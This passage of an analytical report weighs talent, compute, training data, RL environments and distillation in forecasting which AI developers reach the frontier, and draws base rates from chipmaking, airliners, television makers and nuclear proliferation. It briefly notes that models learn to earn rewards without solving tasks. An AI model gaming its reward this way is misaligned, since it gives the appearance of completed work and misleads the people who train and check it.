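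Experience and stability weren't enough by themselves. Anthropic started when training a leading model cost a few million dollars, and it had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mistral had a similar start, with founders from DeepMind and Meta, two of whom had worked on the first Llama model. But it raised far less money and fell well behind.

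None of the newer labs founded by people who left other labs has led the rankings yet, and their founders' experience varies in relevance. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, raised $1.1 billion for a London start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. His record is outstanding, but leading AlphaGo is different from training a large general-purpose language model. Labs can also survive losing founders. Thinking Machines released its first model six months after three of its founding team went back to OpenAI.

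### When AI does the research

If AI systems can do researchers' work, the number of people a lab employs matters less. Whitfill and Wu express this by adding the number of AI researchers a lab has the compute to run to its number of human researchers. Suppose two labs have 300 researchers each, but the first can run 10,000 AI researchers and the second 1,000, each as good as a person. The first lab then has about eight times as much research labor. If the first lab had instead employed 1,000 people and the second 50, AI would have cut the first lab's advantage from 20-fold to about tenfold. In both cases, the ratio of research labor moves toward the tenfold difference in compute.

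AI therefore helps a small team, as Mirendil's one-researcher model suggests, but one with little compute gains less than a rival with a lot. The leaders can also keep their best models for their own researchers. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as to build AI that improves AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed.

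People stay valuable as long as AI can't do some essential part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of interdependent tasks, some of which only humans can do. When the other tasks speed up, the human tasks become the bottleneck, and the few people who do them well matter more. For a forecast one or two years ahead, it makes sense to give less weight to headcount and keep the weight on the people in charge.

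### A checklist for rating a team

1. Has someone now at the lab led a large training run in the past two years, or has the lab itself trained a series of steadily larger models?
2. Does the team include people with experience of pretraining, post-training, data and large clusters?
3. Are the people behind the latest model still there? For a new lab, are the founders?
4. How many people work on research and engineering, and what share of them leaves each year after allowing for growth?
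5. How much compute does the lab have for experiments and for running AI researchers?
6. Does the lab intend to release a general-purpose model?

The first and third questions deserve the most weight. A "no" to the last question rules a lab out while the plan holds, however good its people are.

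## Weighing data and what a late entrant can copy

Public web text is the largest ingredient of training data and the one that least distinguishes developers. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, has published all the data behind its Olmo 3 models, including a cleaned pool of 9 trillion tokens that anyone can download. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100s, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

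Richer developers use more text than Olmo did. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size, was trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, about six times as many. Licensed archives of books, news and scientific papers can supply some of the difference, but a publisher can license the same archive to several developers. Access to these archives therefore depends mostly on money, which an estimate of capital already covers.

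### Data that can still separate developers

Conversations with users are harder to buy. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and their suppliers around the start of 2026, report that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' work into training tasks. But a new lab can begin with very little of this data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek needed only 66,000 pairs of answers to teach R1 what users find helpful. The questions came from public datasets and users who had agreed to share theirs, and DeepSeek used an earlier model to judge which answer was better.

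Developers also pay experts to write examples and to build practice environments for reinforcement learning. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program. An expert writes tasks for it, such as making a table of revenue by region, along with a grader that checks the result. The model then attempts each task many times. In GRPO, a training method that DeepSeek devised, an attempt *i* with reward *r* gets the weight

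$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *G* is the number of attempts at that task. Training reinforces the attempts that beat the group's average. If they all succeed or all fail, the model has nothing to learn from. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that the current model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and a lab might drop a task once the model solves about 70%. Tasks lose their value as models improve, so an early lead in this kind of data doesn't last.

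Companies that used to sell mainly human-written examples now sell environments too, often together with the tasks, so the price of a task is also a rough guide to the cost of an expert's work. The table gives Barber and Denain's figures. Their price for a copy of a simple website comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of these copies.

| Item | Typical price |
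|---|---|
| One task with its grader | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Contract with one supplier | $300,000 to $500,000, often over $1 million a quarter |
| Exclusive use | four to five times the ordinary price |

These sums are small next to the cost of compute. Judging by the number of training steps, DeepSeek's first reasoning run used about 208,000 questions. Buying that many new tasks would cost $42 million to $416 million, compared with an entry cost of $2.2 billion to $3.9 billion a year in late 2026. DeepSeek probably paid far less, because math problems with checkable answers are easy to produce.

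Budgets for reinforcement learning (RL) environments are uncertain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The investment firm Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions of dollars a year, and that this was likely to grow three to five times into 2026. That would put the 2026 total below $500 million. By comparison, Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in a single quarter.

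Training a model on a task can cost more than buying the task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the compute at $2,400 per task, assuming five training runs with 64 attempts each, 500,000 tokens per attempt, and $15 per million tokens. Mechanize sells environments, so it benefits if they look cheap compared with compute. It also attributes the 64 attempts to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's paper describes 16, which would cut the estimate to $600. Even at $600, a lab that buys cheap, poor tasks may waste more on compute than it saves.

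Data quality is harder to buy than quantity. Models learn to earn a reward without solving the task, and preventing this takes many rounds of checking. Barber and Denain's interviewees found it harder to manage experts and check their work than to find them. Much of the difficulty with data is therefore a talent problem.

### Whether owning data has predicted entry

The owners of search engines, social networks and shopping sites have not pulled ahead of everyone else, as they should have if data were a strong predictor. Alibaba has years of data from its shopping sites and far more money than Moonshot, and both companies released models on April 20, 2026. In Epoch AI's spring data, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max preview scored 150.2 on the ECI and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 that month and Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1. Both differences are well within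 the margin of error, so they don't show that the companies with less data were better, but they make it unlikely that a large store of data gives a big advantage.

Google is the best example of a data owner at the frontier, but it also has more chips than almost anyone, so its success is weak evidence of how much data matters. OpenAI and Anthropic had no large user base when they started and gained one by releasing good models, so newcomers get user data mostly as a result of entering the field.

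According to the newsletter Interconnected, ByteDance's video data and Xiaomi's device data are at least as good as Google's or Apple's. Such data may matter more for video generation or robots, which the ECI doesn't measure. For a general-purpose model, a forecaster should give privately owned data much less weight than compute.

### Inventing and copying methods

A late entrant can partly make up for having less compute by using it more efficiently. In its April 2026 analysis, Epoch AI considered three ways to do this: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. For each, it asked whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would gain more than the leaders, since equal gains would leave the gap unchanged.

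Scarce compute gives smaller developers a reason to invent, as with GRPO, and a failed idea wastes less compute on a small run than on a large one. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some of the best ideas, including the transformer, save a larger share of compute on larger runs. Epoch AI concluded that the leaders may even have an advantage in invention.

A late entrant can copy published methods, but this takes time and the copy may be worse. An academic group took about seven months to build RoseTTAFold, a protein-folding system modeled on DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, from limited public information. By Epoch AI's estimate, RoseTTAFold used about half the compute, but it scored about 80% on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. Reasoning models spread faster. DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI first released o1, and R1 used perhaps a tenth of the compute,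 although the figure for o1 is a guess.

Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train a new model. If that took three months, the leaders would have three more months to improve. The leaders can also copy their rivals, most easily those that publish their models and methods, and researchers who change jobs carry know-how both to and from the leaders. Epoch AI heard secondhand that Anthropic had reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Copying probably keeps followers from falling further behind, but there is little sign that it helps them enough to offset a tenfold gap in compute.

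### Training on a rival's outputs

Distillation is the technique most likely to help followers more than leaders. In its original form, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Customers of a commercial model usually see only the finished text, so most people now use the word for the simpler method of training the student on text the teacher wrote. The student learns from worked solutions and doesn't have to discover them by trial and error.

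DeepSeek used R1 as a teacher for much smaller models, which it trained on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of R1 with the smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME is a high school math competition, MATH is a set of mostly easier problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

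| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matches R1 on MATH but gets only about two thirds of its score on GPQA. The smallest student's GPQA score isn't far above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI estimated that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and a hundredfold or more on MATH. These estimates differ so much that neither is a safe guide to general capability.

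*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes training the students on a fine-tuning dataset, so R1's text was enough to teach them. Epoch AI had assumed that they had access to R1's full probabilities, which an outside lab couldn't get. The paper also reports that the students did better than small models trained directly with the same reinforcement learning. Both points make the results more relevant to a company learning from a rival.

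For a broader range of tasks, Epoch AI relied on Olmo 3, which it described as outperforming the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens. It treated sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation because the Olmo team had also made other improvements. Ettinger and colleagues claim less for their model, describing it as "narrowing the gap" to Qwen 3 32B. In their results, the updated Olmo 3.1 beats Qwen on seven of 16 tests and trails it by ten points on GPQA.

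The sixfold saving also leaves out the compute that produced the teachers' text. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the team had used millions of GPU-hours to make synthetic data. Training took about 1.4 million H100-hours. The two figures are for different chips, so they aren't directly comparable, but much of the apparent saving may be compute that the team used to make synthetic data instead. A company that buys a rival's outputs avoids most of this cost, because the rival has already paid to develop the teacher.

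OpenAI's small models are Epoch AI's other example. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini model probably has several times fewer parameters. The difference is clearer on the ECI, where GPT-5 mini scores 4.4 points lower, about half the average gap between the best open and closed models in early 2026.

Epoch AI's overall guess was that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. It rightly called some of its evidence "shoddy". The examples measure savings in pretraining compute, tokens and parameters, which aren't interchangeable. None of them compares the same large general-purpose model trained with and without a rival's outputs, which would settle the question.

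### The dispute over distillation

The question has become political because the best-known followers are Chinese and most of the teacher models are American. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models in violation of its terms. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it argued that these labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic competes with all three labs and supports export controls. It reported the volume of traffic but not how much that traffic improved the labs' models.

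Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully, but expected the effect on DeepSeek's next model to be negligible. For comparison, one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets had 20 billion tokens. At $15 per million tokens, 400 billion would cost only $6 million, which helps explain why Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute.

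On September 8, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made broader accusations in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also argued that DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost excludes the cost of distilled data. The figure leaves out research costs too. The agencies wrote that the campaigns had run "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing directed them.

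China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). A commerce ministry spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Chinese officials had made a similar defense in private talks in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but had made no concrete commitments (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

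American developers also borrow from Chinese labs. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers have built products on Chinese open models. According to Sequoia Capital, Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning Inkling. But Moonshot had released K2.5 for others to use, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their outputs to build competing models.

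Sources agree less on how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a congressional hearing in April, Yusuf Mahmood testified that Chinese companies use distillation to create near-frontier models without costly innovation, while Kyle Chan said that it improves models only to a limited extent and that Chinese labs make real innovations of their own. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a think tank, credited much of Kimi K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. She compared distillation to teaching students to pass tests, which raises their scores more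 than their understanding.

Lambert's more detailed account in *How distillation is used today* supports the view that distillation is one factor among several. A teacher model's answers are most useful for starting a model on an unfamiliar task. The developer then still has to do a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as this stage grows. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. Claude Fable 5 probably contributed nothing to K3, which Moonshot released only five weeks later.

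Moonshot's lag also kept shrinking after Anthropic announced better detection of distillation in February. This is only weak evidence against a large role for distillation, because Moonshot could have distilled other models and probably had more compute for K3. Still, the public evidence better supports calling distillation one factor among several than calling it the main reason. Interconnected predicts that losing access to American models would set some Chinese labs back only temporarily, and would hurt independent labs more than large technology companies.

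### What copying means for a forecast

At the growth rates used in the cost estimates, a developer that always has a tenth of the leaders' compute trails by about ten months. If copying makes each unit of its compute go *s* times as far as it does for the leaders, the lag becomes

$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\ln(10/s)}{\ln 14}$$

where 14 is the factor by which the leaders' effective compute grows each year. A twofold saving cuts the lag to about seven months, and Olmo's sixfold saving cuts it to a little over two. Passing the six-month test takes a saving of about 2.7 times, which is near the middle of what "several-fold" could plausibly mean. The measured lags of four to seven months imply savings of two to four times. Distillation need not account for all of that, since better engineering or tuning for benchmarks would also shorten the measured lag.

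A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute, a capable team and access to good teacher models therefore has a fair chance of staying within six months of them. One with a hundredth of their compute would have to cut the compute it needs by a factor of about 27, far beyond anything in the broad evidence. Outsiders can observe these conditions, so a forecaster can estimate a follower's chances before it releases a model.

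Overtaking is harder to predict. Distilling a leader's models doesn't rule it out, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distill American models, according to ABC News. A distilled model can outperform the model it learned from. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet once outperformed its larger Opus models, which he attributes largely to distillation within the company. A follower could also use copying to get close and then pass the leaders with an invention. But it would need an advance that the leaders didn't have or couldn't quickly copy, and outsiders can rarely see one coming. Evidence that a lab copies well should therefore raise its probability of passing the six-month test much more than its probability of taking first place.

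The forecast also depends on which teacher models remain available. If the leaders reserve their best models for themselves or selected customers, followers will have to learn from weaker ones. The six-month test may not detect this, because it compares only released models. A newcomer limited to open models would start with teachers that are about four months behind on average. To pass the test, it would have about two months to train and release its own model, unless reinforcement learning took it well past its teachers.

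## Base rates from chips, airliners, television and nuclear weapons

An organization can have the chips, money, people and data for a frontier model and still fail to build one, or never try. To estimate its chance of success from its resources, a forecaster needs a base rate, the share of similar past cases that ended in success. Frontier AI has only a few years of history, so forecasters can reasonably borrow base rates from older fields that were also expensive to enter. It is useful to know how many organizations had the means, how many tried and how many succeeded, but few sources count all three.

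### Leading-edge chips

Chipmakers name each manufacturing generation after a length in nanometers (nm). The number shrinks each time, but it long ago lost any clear relationship to the size of the parts on the chip, according to Communications of the ACM. In 2001 the leading generation was 130 nm, and 18 companies had factories that could produce it, according to industry figures in SVMI's *Foundry Wars Begin*. By 2023 the leading generation was 3 nm. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make chips below 10 nm at commercial scale, by the Hoover Institution's count, and all three were already at the leading edge in 2001.

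The rest dropped out a few at a time. Texas Instruments decided in 2007 to stop developing its own leading processes after 45 nm. AMD spun off its factories in 2009 as GlobalFoundries, and Fujitsu and Renesas turned to outside manufacturers for 28 nm. IBM later paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take over its chip factories. GlobalFoundries gave up on 7 nm in 2018 after years of work. According to EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes*, a year later TSMC was the only pure-play foundry (a company that makes chips solely for others) producing at 7 nm, while GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC had got no further than 12 or 14 nm.

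There are eight steps from 130 nm to 7 nm, so the average share of companies that survived each step was

$$\left(\frac{3}{18}\right)^{1/8} \approx 0.80$$

About a fifth of the remaining companies dropped out at each generation, or 8% a year. The starting count is uncertain, and another widely reproduced tally lists 26 manufacturers at 130 nm, which raises the loss to 24% per generation.

Chipmakers dropped out of the leading edge mainly because the price of a factory rose from around $2 billion to closer to $20 billion. A company also has to keep such expensive equipment running all the time, which takes more orders than a small manufacturer can find. Most of the companies that dropped out stayed in business by making older kinds of chips. UMC gets over a third of its wafer revenue from 22 and 28 nm chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The trailing edge foundry roadmap examined*, and the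 OECD describes 90 and 130 nm as popular for chips that manage power. An AI developer could similarly build a healthy business on cheaper models after it stops competing at the frontier, so its revenue alone is weak evidence of whether it still competes there.

Nobody joined the leaders in those 22 years, although SMIC, a Chinese foundry founded in 2000, came closer than the Hoover count implies. Analysts found a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022, and Huawei put one in a phone in August 2023. TSMC had reached volume production at 7 nm in 2018, so SMIC was four to five years behind. It made these chips without the most advanced lithography machines, which it couldn't buy. A forecast that SMIC would make 7 nm chips within two years of TSMC would have been wrong, even though SMIC did eventually make them.

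Rapidus will be a purer test of whether a newcomer can enter. Eight Japanese companies set it up in 2022, the Japanese government is paying for most of it, and IBM supplied the 2 nm technology. Rapidus made working test transistors in July 2025 and plans volume production in 2027, but it has never manufactured chips at volume. Japan's chipmakers stopped developing leading-edge logic at around 40 nm, so few people in the country have recent experience with it. Rapidus counts as an attempt, but not yet as a success or failure.

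### Large airliners

Airliners provide a much smaller sample, and nobody has a good count of the companies that could have built one. Many companies have some of the skills. Japanese firms, for instance, make about 35% of the structure of Boeing's 787. The table covers four well-known attempts to enter or move up in the market.

| Aircraft | Launch | Planned first delivery | Actual first delivery | Outcome |
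|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A300 | 1969 | about 1974 | 1974 | Airbus became one of two market leaders |
| Bombardier CSeries | 2008 | 2013 | 2016 | Airbus took control in 2018 |
| Mitsubishi SpaceJet | 2008 | 2013 | never | canceled in 2023 |
| Comac C919 | 2008 | 2016 | 2022 | in service, mostly in China |

Airbus began in 1970 as a French and German consortium. Governments lent it the money to develop new aircraft and took repayment from sales. The A300 was a good aircraft, but hardly any airlines wanted it at first, and in the mid-1970s Airbus went more than a year without an order. A private company might well have quit, as Lockheed did after selling 250 of its TriStar jets, about half the number it needed to break even. Airbus first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003, 33 years after it started. Long-term state funding was probably necessary, but it went to companies that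 had already built airliners.

Mitsubishi also looked like a strong candidate. It makes the wings of the 787, had support from the Japanese government and spent about a trillion yen on the SpaceJet, a regional jet smaller than the A300. The SpaceJet flew in 2015, but making parts for other companies' aircraft had not given Mitsubishi experience in proving to regulators that a whole aircraft is safe. It had to rearrange wiring and electronics late in the program so that a single accident couldn't disable several systems at once, and it never got the aircraft certified.

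Comac, China's state-owned airliner company, did get its C919 certified by the Chinese regulator. CSIS estimated in 2020 that the company had received $49 billion to $72 billion in state support. The C919 still depends on engines from an American-French joint venture, and Comac delivered only about a dozen of them in 2024, when Airbus delivered 766 aircraft of all types. As with SMIC, whether that counts as success depends on the definition. Comac can build a modern airliner that carries paying passengers, but it isn't yet a serious rival to Airbus or Boeing.

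That makes one or two successes in four attempts, depending on whether Bombardier counts as one. Its aircraft worked well and now sells as the Airbus A220, but developing it cost more than Bombardier could afford, and Airbus got control for a symbolic dollar.

### American television makers

The television industry is better documented, because researchers have traced nearly every company in it. About 177 firms made television sets in the United States at some point after the Second World War. The number active at once peaked at around 90 in 1951 and then fell sharply. By the late 1980s, Zenith was the last large American-owned maker.

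*Dominance by birthright* (Klepper and Simons, 2000) examines whether earlier experience in radio explains which television makers survived. It uses data on every American radio manufacturer and on how long each television maker lasted and how much it innovated. Only a minority of radio makers tried television, and the more experienced ones were more likely to. Those firms then survived longer, innovated more and won larger market shares. The industry became an oligopoly of former radio companies such as RCA, Zenith and Motorola.

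Their explanation is that research pays off in proportion to sales. If a firm sells *Q* sets and spends *r* on research that lowers the cost of each set by *a(r)*, it gains

$$Q \times a(r) - r$$

An idea that saves a dollar per television set is worth a million dollars to a firm that sells a million sets, but only $10,000 to one that sells 10,000. The larger firm therefore does more research, cuts its price and grows further. A small early advantage from radio could compound this way until most other firms had to leave the market.

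Radio companies also had factories, dealers and familiar brands, so the result doesn't isolate the value of know-how. The pattern was also found decades later, rather than forecast in 1946 and then tested. Still, it fits with Mitsubishi's trouble. Experience helps when it comes from making and selling a closely related product.

Steven Klepper also studied spin-offs, companies founded by people who had worked for another firm in the industry. Of the 725 entrants to the American car industry, about 145 were spin-offs. Successful parents produced more of them, and those spin-offs survived longer than most other newcomers. Several early leaders had founders from Olds Motor Works, and Intel's founders came from Fairchild Semiconductor. Klepper's explanation is that employees take working knowledge with them when they leave, often after a disagreement about strategy. Anthropic began the same way.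 A forecast can therefore reasonably include a founder's previous employer, although most spin-offs eventually failed, as most car companies did.

### Nuclear weapons

Forecasters worked harder to make predictions from capability for nuclear weapons than for chips, airliners or television, but their record is poor. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) records that John F. Kennedy, in a televised debate in October 1960, cited indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Four countries had tested a bomb at the time of the debate, and only China had joined them by the end of 1964.

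In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012) reports that, when asked again, he said 15, 20 or 25 nations might have the weapons in the 1970s. His figures for 1975 implied that 11 to 16 countries would join the existing four, roughly four to eight times the actual number. The newcomers by then were China, Israel and, if its single test counts, India.

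These were warnings more than forecasts, and governments acted on them. In the same *President's News Conference* (1963), Kennedy described talks on a shared NATO nuclear force meant to meet Western Europe's security needs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. A prediction of what would happen without intervention can be accurate and still look badly wrong after governments intervene.

But Kennedy's error was typical. Yusuf's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) reviewed forecasts from the start of the Cold War onward and found that most were too pessimistic, and that independent experts were further off than intelligence agencies. The forecasters also worried about the wrong countries. Until 1964 they thought nuclear weapons would inevitably spread among industrialized countries, most of which never built any. Arms Control Wonk's *Predicting Proliferation* (2009) concludes that proliferation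 has been "limited and slow", though its writer admits to having joined in some of these warnings.

#### From means to weapons

*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) has the best count of attempts to build nuclear weapons. One published summary of the paper gives 16 weapons programs, while Bleek's summary at the Belfer Center gives 17. The table's number of countries with the means to build nuclear weapons is a rough figure that Mohamed ElBaradei cited in 2004 as head of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

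| Stage | Countries | Share of the stage above |
|---|---|---|
| Had the know-how by 2004 | 40 or more | |
| Explored a weapons program | 31 | not comparable |
| Launched one | 16 or 17 | 52% to 55% |
| Acquired deliverable weapons | 10 | 59% to 63% |

About a quarter of the countries with the know-how ended up with weapons, and more dropped out before making a serious attempt than at any later stage. Miller (2022), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that countries have seldom used civil nuclear power to get the bomb, although Victor Gilinsky once warned that it offered the "quickest, cheapest, and least risky route". Meyer (1984), in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, found that political and military motives explained which countries went ahead, and rejected the idea that technology sets the pace. Some countries deliberately stopped partway. An essay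 on the history site Bunk describes states that kept adding nuclear capability without making a weapon. Narang (2016), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, calls this hedging and treats it as one of four strategies, each with its own chance of success.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* and a related article, both from 2012, Jacques Hymans counted seven dedicated nuclear weapons projects that started before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started later, six failed, three succeeded after about 17 years, and Iran's was undecided. Hymans blames bad management for the decline. Rulers in countries such as Iraq and Libya bullied their scientists, demanded quick results and rewarded loyalty over competence, so the projects went badly even with plenty of money. Foreign governments also made the later projects harder through inspections, export controls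 and, in Iraq's case, an air raid on a reactor. Those pressures probably account for part of the decline, but they don't explain why Libya struggled to use equipment it had already bought.

#### How well statistical models predict

Political scientists have tried to do better than expert judgment. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a data set that divides the path to a weapon into three stages. They used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a country reaches a stage this year if it hasn't done so already. In the usual form,

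$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \dots}$$

where *h₀* is the risk that all countries share, each *x* is a trait such as income, and each *β* measures how much that trait raises or lowers the risk. The main predictors were economic development, external threats, the lack of a great-power ally's protection and weak ties to the world economy.

In *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke separated opportunity from willingness. Technological capability and security fears helped explain which states started a program. Security fears, economic capacity and domestic politics helped explain which states ended up with weapons. This is mildly encouraging for a forecaster who can observe only resources, because resources carried some information at both stages.

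*The Perils of Predicting Proliferation* (Montgomery and Sagan 2009) points out that the start and end dates of nuclear programs are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely check whether their findings hold up with different dates. With so few cases, a couple of coding decisions can change a result. The proliferation models also leave out prestige and bureaucratic power, which are hard to measure.

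Mark Bell tested the models more rigorously in 2016. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023) summarizes his results. Bell took 31 variables from the literature and found that most did not keep their effect when the other variables in the model changed. He then used cross-validation, which fits a model to some of the cases and tests it on the rest, and random forests, which find complex patterns by repeatedly splitting the data. No variable consistently explained or predicted proliferation, and the published models did little better than an extremely simple one.

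Rare events are hard to predict even with a good model. If one country in a thousand acquires nuclear weapons in a given year, which is close to the historical rate, a model that detects 90% of those cases with a 5% false alarm rate will be right in only about one alarm in 57. If a fifth of the candidates succeed, 82% of the alarms from a model with the same error rates will be right. A forecaster who starts from a short list of well-funded AI developers is in a situation like the second, so the poor record on nuclear weapons isn't a reason to give up on forecasting which developers will reach the frontier.

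Solingen and Malnight accept most of Bell's findings but attribute part of them to bad measurement. Their preferred predictor is whether a country's ruling coalition wants to open the economy to the world. Most studies instead use the ratio of trade to output, which was still very low when South Korea's Park Chung-hee turned toward exports in 1964. Their criticism of this proxy is fair, but the alternative is Solingen's own theory, and the support they cite for it comes from comparing known cases rather than predicting new ones. AI forecasts face a similar measurement problem because an owner's intentions are harder to find out than its chip count.

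Some researchers have built models to forecast nuclear proliferation. *Predicting Proliferation* (Kaplow and Gartzke, 2016) used statistical learning to test which theories predicted cases not used to fit the model. Researchers at PNNL, an American national laboratory, made "back-casts" for past years using only the inputs from each year, and found that technical and social factors together predicted better than either kind alone. They also refined the model in response to their tests, which usually inflates measured accuracy. In 2024 Kaplow fitted models to a moving window of years, tested them on other periods, and found that the causes of proliferation had shifted over time, so a model fitted to one period could mislead in another. Similarly, the relationship between compute and success in AI in 2023 may not hold in 2028.

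### Why these industries stay concentrated

*Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), by the economist John Sutton, gives a general explanation of why some markets have few competitors. A sunk cost is money that a firm can't get back if it leaves. When the sunk cost is fixed, such as the price of a basic factory, a bigger market has room for more firms. But when firms compete by spending on quality, through research or advertising, the leaders respond to a bigger market by spending more, so the cost of entry rises with sales. In one simple version, a product that is 1% better costs *γ*% more to develop, and the number of equal firms *N* that can cover their costs satisfies $2(N-1)^2/N = \gamma$. There is room for three firms if *γ* is 4 and six if *γ* is 10. Market size doesn't appear in the equation, so doubling sales doubles what each firm spends without making room for more firms.

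The theory fits chips and large airliners well, and it also describes AI developers that put growing revenue into larger research budgets. It is less clear that AI has reached the stage the theory describes. The OECD's count of developers on its economic frontier has kept rising while spending rose sharply. American television manufacturing looked similar in 1951, just before most of its makers disappeared. The theory also assumes that customers agree on what quality means. If buyers want different things, such as cheap models, private ones or ones that write good code, more firms can survive.

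### What transfers to AI

The closest parallel with AI is that many organizations with the means to enter a field never tried. Most radio makers stayed out of television, and most countries that could have built a bomb didn't. Similarly, some large companies have plenty of AI chips but use them for purposes other than frontier development. A forecaster should therefore look for evidence of a serious attempt before giving much weight to an organization's resources. Related experience and competent management also seem to have mattered in all four cases.

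The biggest difference is that an AI developer can rent a large cluster, train a model and hand the chips back. A country can't rent a plutonium reactor, and a chipmaker that wants its own 3 nm process has to build a factory first. In this respect an AI developer resembles a company like Nvidia, which designs chips and pays TSMC to make them. New chip designers kept appearing while manufacturers were dropping out, so the 20% loss per generation is a better guide to who will own the largest data centers than to who will train good models in them. Renting makes a first attempt cheaper, although a developer still can't recover the money it spends on a failed training run.

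Methods also spread much faster in AI. SMIC was four to five years behind TSMC at 7 nm, while Chinese AI developers trail the leaders by months. But fast copying may not keep many companies in the field. Most of RCA's competitors in television failed even though RCA licensed its patents widely, which gave them legal access to the main inventions.

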